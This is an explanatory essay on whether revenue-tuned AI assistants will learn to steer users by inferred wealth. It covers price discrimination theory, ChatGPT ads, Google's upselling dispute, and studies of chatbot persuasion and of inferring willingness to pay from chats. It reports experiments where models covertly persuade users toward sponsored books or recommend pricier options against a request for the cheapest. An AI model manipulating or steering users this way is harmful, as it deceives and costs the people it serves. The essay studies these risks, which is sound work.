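# Will commercially tuned AI assistants learn to segment users by inferred ability to pay?

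## What segmenting users by ability to pay means

Segmentation means treating customers differently according to which group the seller thinks they belong to. Airlines do it with advance-booking rules, and museums do it with student discounts. An AI assistant that helps people choose hotels or insurance could do it from conversation alone, because the way people write often hints at what they can afford. Whether an assistant would learn to do this depends partly on what its deployer rewards. The deployer is the company that offers the assistant to users and earns money from it, whether or not it trained the model. An assistant is commercially tuned if its training, instructions or selection depend partly on revenue, such as sales, commissions or advertising income.

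Suppose two people ask the same assistant for a central hotel in Lisbon for one night. Ana mentions that she is flying in for a board meeting, and Ben mentions that he is taking the overnight bus after his shift. Neither names a budget, and the assistant can offer three hotels, at €95, €160 and €310. Without segmentation, Ana and Ben get the same hotels in the same order. With it, Ana reads first about the €310 hotel and its quiet rooms, then about the €160 one as a fallback, and isn't told about the €95 one. Ben gets the €95 hotel first, with a note on free cancellation. The prices are the same for both of them. The assistant is segmenting users if its reply varies with a wealth cue, meaning anything in the conversation that carries information about ability to pay, even if nothing in the system labels Ana rich or Ben poor.

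An assistant's replies aren't written in advance. Its behaviour develops through several stages of training, and commercial incentives can influence most of them. In pretraining, a developer adjusts a model until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. That text includes travel columns and forum advice in which writers recommend different hotels to executives and backpackers, so the model learns to associate each group with a type of hotel before anyone has considered revenue.

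Further training then scores the model's replies and shifts the model towards those that score well. The score is called the reward. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two versions. Training on human feedback typically favours broadly desirable conversational traits, such as helpfulness and cooperation. Training on "verifiable" rewards uses a program to compute the outcome, such as the profit on a deal.

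The deployer's instructions come next, as text the model receives before every conversation. Selection comes last. The deployer tries several versions on live users, compares bookings or income, and keeps the winner. Hotel sites ran similar tests long before chat assistants existed. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues found, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, that Expedia and Hotels.com were running tests that steered some users towards more expensive hotels. Selection can favour revenue even when the developer trained every version purely for helpfulness.

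### Willingness to pay and the three degrees of price discrimination

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for a particular product. Ability to pay is what the person's income and wealth allow. Ability influences willingness, but so do taste and who is paying. A millionaire who only wants a bed for the night may refuse to pay more than €100, while a junior employee on expenses may readily accept €300. Ana's board meeting might therefore be better evidence of her employer's money than of her own.

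Consumer surplus is the total difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. A seller who can judge what each customer would pay can try to capture this part of the product's value.

Suppose a hotel has plenty of empty rooms, which cost it nothing to fill. Two business travellers, Ana and Carl, would pay up to €200 and €160 for a standard room. Ben would pay up to €120, and Dina, a student, up to €80. If the hotel must set a single price, €120 brings in the most revenue. At that price, Ana, Carl and Ben book, leaving Ana with a surplus of €80 and Carl with €40, while Dina stays away.

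The economist Arthur Pigou distinguished three ways of doing better than the single price in 1920, and a background note by the competition secretariat of the rich countries' policy forum, the OECD's *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018), restates them in their modern form:

- First-degree discrimination charges each buyer their full willingness to pay. It is a theoretical benchmark, since the seller would have to observe every relevant difference between buyers.
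- Second-degree discrimination, or versioning, offers everyone the same menu and lets buyers sort themselves. Say a deluxe room is worth €70 more than a standard one to Ana and Carl, but only €10 more to Ben and Dina, and costs the hotel no more to provide. Priced at €185, it attracts the first two and leaves Ben with the standard room.
- Third-degree discrimination, or group pricing, sets a different price for each group that the seller can recognise, here €160 for business travellers and €80 for everyone else.

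| Scheme | Ana pays | Carl pays | Ben pays | Dina pays | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | €120 | €120 | €120 | no booking | €360 | €120 |
| First degree | €200 | €160 | €120 | €80 | €560 | €0 |
| Second degree | €185 (deluxe) | €185 (deluxe) | €120 | no booking | €490 | €130 |
| Third degree | €160 | €160 | €80 | €80 | €480 | €80 |

Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare call the names "first-degree", "second-degree" and "third-degree" unhelpful and out of order. The criticism is partly fair, because group pricing (third-degree) is a coarse approximation of first-degree pricing, and both need information about the buyer, while versioning (second-degree) doesn't. In this example, group pricing costs Ana and Carl €40 each and lets Dina travel. With other patterns of demand, different buyers would gain or lose.

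### Steering: segmentation without setting a price

Personalized pricing means charging people different prices for the same product based on data about them. The OECD note uses the term broadly, for any consumer pricing in which prices depend on personal characteristics and behavior and rise with willingness to pay. This definition therefore covers prices set for individuals or for groups, even if they are below the most a customer would pay.

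Most assistants cannot charge users different prices, because the hotel or the airline sets the price. An assistant does control which products a user sees, in what order and in what words. Varying these between users while each product's price stays the same for everyone is called steering, which the OECD note lists as a separate practice. Andras Miklós, who teaches at the University of Rochester's business school, told Yeltekin (2025), in *Inside the Ethics of Steering Consumers Online*, that firms such as the travel site Orbitz responded to reports of steering by pointing out that they had charged everyone the same price.

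That defence may not be worth much to the buyer. In the example of the four travellers, suppose the hotel lists the standard room at €120 and the deluxe room at €210. Anyone who sees both takes the standard room or nothing, because the upgrade costs €90 and is worth at most €70 to any of them. Revenue is €360. If an assistant instead mentions only the deluxe room to Ana and Carl, and only the standard room to Ben and Dina, revenue rises to €540. Ana and Carl book the deluxe room because it is still worth its price to them, but each loses €20 of surplus. Showing only the deluxe room to all four would bring in just €420, since Ben would not book. The extra revenue therefore comes from telling the travellers apart, and an assistant on commission would share in it without changing any price.

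Steering also succeeds under different conditions. According to the OECD note, price discrimination requires that the seller can gauge what buyers would pay, that buyers can't resell to one another, and that the seller has some market power. Resale isn't a concern with steering, because no buyer gets the same product at a lower price. But steering is vulnerable to comparison, since Ana can find the standard room just by looking at the hotel's own site.

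*Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) cites evidence that many online shoppers search little and often do not scroll past the first set of suggestions. A chat reply makes it even easier to stop there. Hannak and colleagues observe that steering is possible on shopping sites because the default order follows something vague, like "Best Match", instead of price. Shopping sites usually also have a button that sorts by price. A chat reply that names two hotels in a paragraph has no such button, and the user may not know that a third hotel exists.

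### Four origins

A segmenting reply looks much the same whatever produced it, but there are four quite different ways for it to come about.

The deployer may design the segmentation. At Orbitz, engineers chose Apple computers as the cue and wrote a rule that ranked more expensive hotels higher, in some locations, for people using them. Hannak and colleagues report that Orbitz dropped the practice after a month.

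The deployer may also request segmentation in the assistant's instructions, for example by telling it to lead with premium options when a user seems affluent. This takes one sentence and no engineering, since the model already associates board meetings with expensive hotels. Both origins leave a record that an auditor could in principle find.

The third origin leaves no such record. A developer rewards the assistant for revenue, without any reference to wealth, and the assistant learns to segment users because doing so raises revenue. Liu and colleagues showed the general mechanism by training a language model to sell a catalogue of similar products to several buyers at once in a simulated market. Each buyer could purchase at most one item and privately valued each item differently. The seller never saw those valuations, and it had too few messages to finish negotiating with every buyer.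 Its only economic reward, given at the end, was the surplus it had extracted across the whole catalogue. It received no reward for finding out what buyers would pay or for matching buyers to products, yet its matching improved as its profit rose. It eventually equalled or beat far larger general-purpose models on both profit and matching.

This is quite different from the case of Ana and Ben. The trained seller negotiated prices, which is closer to personalized pricing than to steering, and its objective was profit, with no weight on the buyer's benefit. Even so, a reward based purely on money can teach a model to probe what people would pay and act on what it learns.

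Finally, segmentation can be a by-product of ordinary helpfulness, even when no revenue is involved. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs, then used the choices to estimate how much each model would pay for a given extra. When the prompt described a student travelling on as small a budget as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two models did so in more than 95% of cases. When it described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, the value implied by GPT-4o's choices for access to the hotel club rose from about HK$1,350 a night to about HK$12,700. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so price had almost no effect on its choices.

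Those prompts stated the user's budget, and a good human travel agent would have responded to it too, though less extremely. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) left the budget out. Their simulated users made identical requests, such as needing to be in Chicago for a meeting, and the models could learn about users' finances only from a profile or an email inbox. Eight of the 13 models still recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. The options had fixed prices, and the models had no instruction to earn money.

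The title question is mainly about the third origin, learned segmentation. Incidental segmentation complicates it in two ways. First, training on revenue could strengthen a tendency that many models already have, rather than create a new one. Second, finding that a commercially tuned assistant segments its users would not show that the revenue reward caused it. Showing that would require comparing the assistant with the same model trained without the reward, to see how much of the gap appears in both.

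### Whose interest the tailoring serves

Recommending the €95 hotel to Ben may simply be good advice. User-serving tailoring adjusts a recommendation to a person's means because that makes it better for the person, while revenue-serving tailoring does so because the deployer earns more. Both can produce the same recommendation. If Ana values a quiet room before a board meeting, an assistant trying to help her and one trying to earn a commission will both name the €310 hotel.

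In a model by Heidhues and colleagues, an intermediary recommends one product and earns a fixed commission if the consumer buys it. The consumer's estimate of the product's value is its true value plus a mistake, and the consumer cannot separate the two. The intermediary can raise the chance of a sale by finding products the consumer will truly value, products the consumer will overrate, or products that look good to the consumer for either reason. Only the first approach reliably finds products that are good for the buyer.

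The three economists suspect that commercial practice leans towards the other two. An experiment on how to present a given product leaves the product unchanged, so the seller learns only about buyers' errors. They cite the search engine Bing, which raised annual revenue by more than $100 million by moving information from an advertisement's text into its title. They call their conclusions about real practice somewhat speculative, since there is little evidence on how firms steer. Still, the reasoning fits an assistant whose training rewards completed bookings, because a booking made in error counts as much as any other. The economists assume a fixed commission, but a percentage commission adds another incentive, since the deployer earns more from the more expensive room even when both rooms would sell equally well.

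It is often impossible to tell from a reply alone whether an assistant tailored it to serve the user or to raise revenue. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own measurements. When a model recommends higher prices to richer users, the effect on their welfare is unclear, because richer people may well prefer the better seat. To get around this, the researchers had the user ask for the cheapest option. Recommending a more expensive option to the wealthier user then goes against the request, and some models still did so. This test detects a failure to serve the user, but it cannot show that revenue was the cause, and revenue played no part in their experiments. One could test for revenue directly by keeping the user and the hotels fixed and changing only which hotel pays the commission, which should not affect advice that serves the user.

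### The links of the chain

For a commercially tuned assistant to learn to segment its users by ability to pay, and for that to matter, five things must all hold:

1. Revenue enters the objective. Something that shapes the assistant, whether a reward or a rule for choosing between versions, has to count the deployer's income, with enough weight against the user's benefit to change replies. The usual symbol for such a weight is λ.
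2. Conversation reveals ability to pay. The cues must be common enough, and accurate enough, to act on.
3. Using the cues raises revenue. In the hotel example it did, but a wrong guess loses a sale, and a user who notices may leave for good.
4. Training finds the strategy. A profitable pattern can exist without a noisy reward ever picking it out, and other parts of the training may push against it.
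5. Purchases shift. If Ana checks the hotel's own site and books the standard room, the assistant has segmented its recommendations and changed nothing that she pays.

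## How deployer revenue reaches an assistant

A deployer's income can influence an assistant's recommendations even if nobody trains the model to sell. The deployer can write its commercial interests into the assistant's instructions, earn commissions, run advertisements beside the answers, train the model on completed bookings, or try several versions on live users and keep the one that earns the most. Optimizing a model for revenue can produce sales strategies that nobody described, whereas a model that is only instructed to sell does roughly what the instruction describes.

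### Instructions and search tools

Instructions are the easiest route because the deployer can rewrite them in minutes without changing the model itself. Some instructions prescribe a behaviour, such as naming partner hotels first. Others might give the model the commission on each hotel and the goal of earning as much as possible. The model then has to work out its own selling strategy, and its training has already given it enough information about executives and backpackers to treat Ana and Ben differently.

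Revenue can also enter through the search tool that supplies the assistant's options. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) points out that online retailers may rank products by expected revenue rather than by quality or fit. An assistant that picks from the top of such a list will favour profitable products even if its instructions mention only helpfulness. This could easily happen when a retailer runs its own assistant, as Amazon does with Rufus.

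### Commissions

Suppose the deployer earns a 15% commission on every booking, which comes to €14.25, €24 and €46.50 for the three Lisbon hotels. The commission is part of a contract between the deployer and the hotels, and it can affect the assistant's replies only if these figures enter the model's instructions, training or selection.

Now suppose the deployer trains the model on a reward equal to the user's benefit plus λ times the commission. Net of price, the €160 hotel is the best choice for Ana, and €20 better for her than the €310 one. But the €310 hotel pays €22.50 more in commission, so it scores higher whenever λ is above 20 ÷ 22.50, or about 0.89. Ben would be €150 worse off in the €310 hotel than in the €95 one, and the extra commission is €32.25, so λ would have to exceed about 4.65 before the reward favoured the €310 hotel for him. A model that maximizes this reward with λ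 set to 1 therefore pushes Ana, but not Ben, into the €310 hotel. The reward doesn't depend directly on wealth and λ is the same for everyone, but the model treats them differently because overspending hurts Ben more.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only adults on the Free and Go plans see them, not subscribers to Plus or other more expensive plans. OpenAI therefore already sorts its users by willingness to pay through ordinary versioning.

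ChatGPT displays labeled ads below its answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads do not influence the answers and that it optimizes them for helpfulness to the user. By default, the chat model has no access to information about which ads appear. If this is accurate, OpenAI neither gives the chat model information about advertising revenue nor optimizes it for that revenue.

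The ad system is a different matter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations, and uses them to look for matching ads.
2. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks cover eligibility, relevance, likely engagement, advertisers' budgets and OpenAI's policies.
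4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

The ad system runs on models and code separate from those that produce the answers, but it still analyzes the conversation closely. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets "multi-turn intent", meaning what the user wants as it emerges over several messages.

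OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price" but doesn't give a formula. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The highest product wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a luxury hotel bids $5 a click and a hostel bids $3. For Ana, their relevance scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so the luxury hotel wins by 4.0 to 1.2 and pays $1.50. For Ben, the scores are 0.3 and 0.9, so the hostel wins by 2.7 to 1.5 and pays about $1.67. If people who mention board meetings click on luxury hotels more often, a relevance score based on expected clicks can segment them without estimating anyone's wealth.

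The signals that OpenAI lists could allow this. OpenAI's FAQ *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the current conversation, general location and language, plus past chats, memories and earlier interactions with ads for users who have personalization on. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* also mentions device type, the cue that Orbitz once used. Neither source lists income, but Ana's board meeting is part of her current conversation, which the system uses even if she turns personalization off. Advertisers can also submit "context hints" describing the conversations they want their ads to appear near, and a hotel could presumably describe business travel. OpenAI promises guardrails against narrow targeting and doesn't share chats with advertisers.

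So far, this segmentation applies to labelled advertisements and leaves the advice unchanged. Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing with selected advertisers in the United States in September 2026, blur that boundary. Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that a user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with a business's sponsored agent. OpenAI describes this conversation as distinct from ChatGPT's "independent answers", so its promise about those answers doesn't extend to the agent. OpenAI expects users to explain what matters to them and ask follow-up questions, which is also how a human salesperson learns a customer's budget. Of OpenAI's advertising products, this one seems the most likely to segment advice by ability to pay.

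### Training and live tests

Training on conversions (such as completed bookings) or retention (whether users come back) would optimize the model itself. Retention is probably the less harmful target, since a user who feels cheated may leave, but it offers little protection against steering that the user never notices.

OpenAI optimizes its advertising for commercial outcomes. Advertisers can choose campaigns that aim for conversions, and OpenAI uses data from their websites to measure and improve the results. EconoTimes describes the model that nominates ads as "post-trained", meaning it was trained further after pretraining, but doesn't state the objective of that training.

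For the chat model, OpenAI's statement about helpfulness implies that revenue plays no part in training. The company also states that it doesn't optimize for time spent and puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Neither statement explains how OpenAI measures helpfulness, and outsiders have no way to check. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users cannot audit whether OpenAI has subtly tweaked answers to favour a product without access to the training data or fine-tuning process. The objection is right about auditing, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI has tweaked anything. When any deployer keeps its training private, the public can't know whether it trains on revenue unless the deployer discloses this.

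Choosing between versions by revenue is a much weaker form of optimization than training. Picking the best of eight prompts provides at most three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers, whereas training can make many thousands of small adjustments. A live test therefore can't build an elaborate sales strategy from nothing, but it can select a version that already segments users. Such versions may be easy to find, since most of the models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested segmented users without any commercial instruction.

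OpenAI has used live results to decide whether to expand advertising, even if not to choose between models. In March 2026 it reported that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them, and it cited these results to support the pilot's next phase. Measures of trust are a reasonable safeguard against steering that annoys people, but they won't detect steering that people don't recognize.

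### The dispute over Google's upselling

Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol on 11 January 2026, with partners including Shopify, Etsy, Target and Walmart. This shared standard lets AI agents communicate with retailers' systems, so that people can buy products inside the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The public roadmap listed "cross-sell and upsell modules", which would enable "personalized recommendations and upsells based on user context".

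Lindsay Owens, executive director of the economics think tank Groundwork Collaborative, described this on X as "analyzing your chat data and using it to overcharge you". Google called such claims inaccurate. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can't Raise Prices*, Google said that it prohibits merchants from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites, and that upselling only means showing people premium options that might interest them. Google added that a related pilot, Direct Offers, can lower a price or add extras such as free shipping, but cannot raise a price.

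Owens and Google were largely arguing about different practices. Google denied that a given product would cost more on its service, while the roadmap was about which products people see. If Gemini shows Ana the deluxe room and Ben the standard one, both at the prices on the hotel's own site, the hotel has obeyed Google's rule, but Gemini has still steered them to different rooms. Owens's word "overcharge" made Google's denial easier, because the roadmap's line on upsells didn't mention raising anyone's price.

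A rule against higher prices also does not prevent personalized pricing. In the example of the four travellers, the hotel could reproduce the group pricing by listing the room at €160 on its own site and on Google, then sending Ben and Dina an offer of half off. Every offer would lower a price, but Ana and Carl would still pay more than they would under a single price for everyone.

After repeating Owens's criticism, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter on 3 February with 12 questions to be answered by 17 February. Several directly concern steering. Warren asked whether "user context" would include financial data or private communications such as email, and how users would learn that Gemini had suggested a product because of upselling objectives. She also asked whether Google contractually requires retailers to charge the same prices on their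 own sites. Warren overstates one point when she writes that Google has admitted it will use sensitive data to help retailers upsell. In the replies that Search Engine Journal quotes, Google defended upselling without mentioning sensitive data.

The roadmap, as Warren quotes it, describes upselling as a capability "for businesses", so the retailer's software might choose the upsell and Gemini might only display it. Google would then not need to train Gemini on revenue or instruct it to sell. The difference would probably matter little to a user who sees the upsell during a conversation with Gemini.

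### How far an instruction moves buyers

Instructions alone can have a large effect on what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick one book, which they expected to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a conventional search page, and the others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers changed only the instructions and the way the products appeared, and didn't train any of the models to sell.

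| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

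Random choice would have produced a sponsored-book share of about 20%. Putting sponsored books first in the chat had little more effect than putting them first on a search page, and the difference was not statistically significant. The increase came from the model's words. Labels and a warning reduced the share by 5.7 percentage points, which was also not significant. The five models did not differ reliably, so the result isn't specific to one company's product.

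Models instructed to hide their intent persuaded far fewer people than models that persuaded openly, though still many more than placement alone did. A deployer that measures only sales would prefer open persuasion, while one that worries about its reputation might accept fewer sales to be harder to catch. Even under open persuasion, only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias.

These choices were low-stakes, since the books cost between $2.99 and $10 and participants weren't spending their own money. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the chosen book, only 30% to 39% of participants kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. People therefore valued the books they had been talked into about as much as other participants valued theirs. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models created genuine conviction, but most people in every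 group preferred the dollar, so conviction wasn't very strong in any group. After learning which books were sponsored, a further five percentage points or so gave up their book in each of the three persuasion groups. It might be much harder for an assistant to persuade someone to spend an extra €150 on a hotel.

An earlier experiment by Werner and colleagues used a simpler set-up, with two products and a hypothetical purchase. A shopping assistant running on GPT-4 asked about participants' preferences and then subtly steered them towards one of the products. The researchers varied which product it promoted, and they estimate that about 36% of participants would have switched their choice if it had promoted the other one. About 39% didn't notice the steering, and the effect was weaker but still significant among those who did. This fits the finding that "Sponsored" labels barely helped.

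Both experiments measured choices but not spending. Zac and Gal, writing on the University of Chicago's ProMarket site, describe an experiment that measured spending. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. A control group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a customized ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products within the budget. The steered group spent over €1 more on average than the control group, but the products they bought didn't have noticeably better Amazon ratings.

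An extra euro is about 7% of the €15 budget, a far smaller shift than the one in book choices. That cap left the assistant little room to increase spending, and participants had a reason to care about price. People who used the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini also spent more than the control group, although nobody had told those models to sell. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the models' preference for established brands, whereas Amazon's search favours bestsellers. Anyone who compares a commercially tuned assistant with a search page would therefore mistake some of this brand preference for the effect of revenue.

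### What tailoring adds to persuasion

An assistant that segments its users has to treat them differently, so general persuasiveness isn't enough. The book experiment hints at how much tailoring helps. In the open persuasion group, the models used personalized appeals 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. When this gap was larger in a conversation, the participant was more likely to choose a sponsored book. In Salvi and colleagues' statistical model, personalization had a coefficient of 11.8 percentage points.

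Making the alternatives look worse was more strongly associated with success. Adding caveats and warnings to unsponsored books had a coefficient of 20.9 points, and describing them in flat, perfunctory terms had one of 18.9. An assistant can do both without knowing anything about the user.

None of the three coefficients measures a causal effect, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each conversation. A reader who describes her tastes in detail gives the model more to personalize with, and she may also be easier to persuade. The instruction to conceal persuasion cut the gap in personalized appeals to 33 points and lowered sales of the sponsored books, but it also made the models less dismissive of the alternatives, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The experiment by Werner and colleagues, in which the assistant asked everyone about their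 preferences whichever product it was promoting, can't separate them either.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the models could tailor the sales pitch to each reader but not the product. An assistant that segments users by means would first choose a product that suits the customer's budget, and would probably need less persuasion to sell it. Salvi and colleagues expect that matching sponsored products to users would make the effect stronger, which seems likely.

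An experiment could measure the value of tailoring by randomly assigning users to two groups and having an assistant promote the same hotel to both, but letting it read users' earlier messages in only one. A third group, in which the assistant could read those messages and also choose which hotel to promote, would show how much more it earns by matching hotels to users' means.

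## What a conversation reveals about ability to pay

An assistant needs evidence of users' means to match hotels to what they can afford. Users provide four main kinds: what they say about money, facts about their lives that correlate with money, the words they choose, and the way they shop. Some of this evidence helps an assistant estimate income, and some helps it estimate what a person would pay for the product under discussion. An assistant could estimate one well and the other badly.

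### Types of wealth cue

A stated budget is the most direct cue, though a careful buyer may name a figure below their true limit. It also concerns only one purchase and reveals little about income. Direct evidence of income is scarcer. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to look for 21 personal attributes in transcripts of real counselling sessions. The model found grounds for guessing the client's family income, relative to the poverty line, in only 10.4% of the transcripts, even though people in counselling talk about themselves at length.

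GPT-5.4 found evidence of an occupation more often, in 25.9% of the same transcripts. The researchers could check its guesses only in 240 simulated chats, in which another model played patients based on profiles from a national health survey. GPT-5.4 guessed an occupation in 108 of these chats, and its first guess was right 64.8% of the time. It guessed income in eight chats and was right in three.

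The places a user mentions are also indirect evidence of ability to pay. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) uses six pairs of American ZIP codes to signal wealth or poverty to a model, and reports that median household income in the richer area of each pair is 2.4 to 6.6 times that in the poorer one. A user who asks for a restaurant within walking distance of home may reveal just as much. But an area's median income can be misleading about an individual resident, such as a student who rents a room in an expensive district.

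A user's vocabulary may hint at ability to pay through brand names, professional jargon, and words about money such as "splurge" or "afford". Writing style is another signal, but it can badly mislead a model. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) gave a model the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing messages in which users described their demographics. The model misjudged the country of about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often taking them for Americans or Britons, partly because they wrote fluent English. An assistant that inferred wealth from nationality would probably overestimate what many of these users could afford.

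Shopping behaviour covers the features people ask about and how they react to a price. When the assistant mentions the €160 hotel, Ben might ask whether breakfast is included and whether there is anything cheaper, while Ana might ask only about noise. An assistant can't make Ana mention a board meeting, but it can always name a price and see how she responds. The seller that Liu and colleagues trained on profit learned to probe buyers in much the same way.

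Users can't easily hide such cues, because they don't know which ones matter. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight attributes, including income, a language model could infer from each. The participants did little better than chance. When the researchers told them which attribute was exposed and asked them to rewrite the text to conceal it, only 28% of the rewrites worked.

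### Estimating willingness to pay from a transcript

*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) measured how much a shopping conversation reveals about willingness to pay. One language model, acting as the buyer, talked to another, acting as the seller, about wireless headphones for up to four turns. The seller stocked five pairs, priced from $49.99 to $399.99, and had instructions not to push expensive products or ask about budgets. A separate model then read the transcript, without the price list, and estimated the most the buyer would pay. The study included 720 conversations, 60 for each of six target values in each of two conditions.

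In one condition, the buyer model received a description of the consumer it was shopping for, with no dollar figure. The $50 consumer was a graduate student on a very tight budget, the $200 consumer was a consultant who travelled often, and the $500 consumer was an audiophile who owned thousands of dollars' worth of equipment. In the other condition, the buyer model received only a maximum budget and an instruction to keep it secret.

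Alavi and Nozari also ran two checks on the described shoppers. In one, they used a model to delete personal details, such as jobs, possessions and remarks about finances, from the finished transcripts. In the other, they rewrote the descriptions without any financial vocabulary and generated new conversations.

| Target | Described shopper | Personal details deleted from transcript | No financial words in description | Hidden budget |
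|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 | $222 |
| **Slope** | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| **Average error** | $48 | $50 | $58 | $92 |

The slope is b in the fitted line estimate = a + b × target. At a slope of 1, a shopper worth $100 more to the seller gets an estimate that is $100 higher on average. At a slope of 0, the estimates don't change with the target. The slope was 1.00 for the described shoppers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.05. With hidden budgets, it was only 0.21, so the estimates stayed near the middle of the range whatever the buyer could spend.

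A slope of 1.00 is compatible with an average error of $48. Adding $50 to every estimate would make each one worse but leave the slope unchanged. Something like this happened here, as the average estimate was above the target for all six descriptions, by about $34 overall. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the slope. Estimates for the audiophile averaged $510, which is $10 above the target, but a typical one was off by $44.

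The estimates are too crude for setting individual prices at the bottom of the range, because a seller that charged the student $88 would lose the sale. Steering requires less precision. Suppose the target is each shopper's spending limit. A seller that used the average estimate to pick the most expensive pair each shopper would buy would pick correctly for five of the six descriptions. It would offer the consultant the $249.99 pair instead of the $149.99 one.

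The estimates depended heavily on the prices mentioned in the conversation. When Alavi and Nozari removed every dollar amount and some common phrases about budgets, the model still ranked the six descriptions correctly, but it put the audiophile's limit at $1,390 on average. The slope rose to 2.90 and the average error to $331. An assistant that recommends products would normally know their prices, so it wouldn't face this problem.

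### How much of the signal is shopping behaviour

When Alavi and Nozari deleted personal details from the transcripts, the slope fell only from 1.00 to 0.93. They conclude that willingness to pay shows in how buyers shop rather than who they claim to be. The estimating model's explanations are consistent with this. Its estimate for the student was based on hesitation over a $40 difference between two pairs, and its estimate for the audiophile on technical questions and the lack of any objection to the $399.99 pair.

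However, the edited transcripts still contained the seller's offers, which the seller had made after reading the text that was later deleted. In one published conversation, the buyer opens by mentioning graduate school, and the seller responds by recommending the $49.99 pair, with the $89.99 pair as a step up. Deleting the mention of graduate school leaves both recommendations in place, so the estimating model could have learned a lot from the seller's offers. The editing was also imperfect, since one buyer's opening line still asked for something "reasonably priced". Repeating the test on only the buyer's side of the conversation would show how much of the 0.93 reflects shopping behaviour.

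Removing financial words from the descriptions had a larger effect, especially at the bottom of the range. The estimate for the graduate student rose from $88 to $142, above the estimate for a nursing student who worked part-time in a café. Without the statement that every dollar mattered, the buyer model didn't shop like someone short of money. In this experiment, explicit mentions of hardship were a much better sign of a poor shopper than occupation was.

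The low slope for hidden budgets doesn't show that people can protect themselves by not mentioning their budget. Those simulated buyers had only a spending limit, whereas a real person with $500 to spend on headphones also has a job, tastes and circumstances that could influence what they ask.

### Why real buyers may be harder to read

Alavi and Nozari chose the target values themselves and did not measure what actual graduate students or consultants would pay for headphones. The slope of 1.00 therefore shows that a model could recover the price level they had in mind when they wrote each description, but not that it could predict a person's behaviour.

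A single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, and edited the transcripts. If it associates students with cheap headphones, it will act on that association as a buyer and rely on it as an estimator. Alavi and Nozari draw on theories of how language models play characters to argue that other models would behave similarly. That may be true, but the argument doesn't extend to people, who aren't instructed to behave like typical members of their profession.

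Real people also vary more. Sixty conversations based on one description all portray the same character, whereas a group of sixty real graduate students would include some with wealthy parents and some who love music. When Alavi and Nozari wrote alternative descriptions for the $300 level, the average estimate was $290 for an investment analyst and $480 for an audio engineer. The engineer probably doesn't earn more than the analyst, so the model seems to have responded to an interest in sound, which affects willingness to pay for headphones but is weak evidence of wealth.

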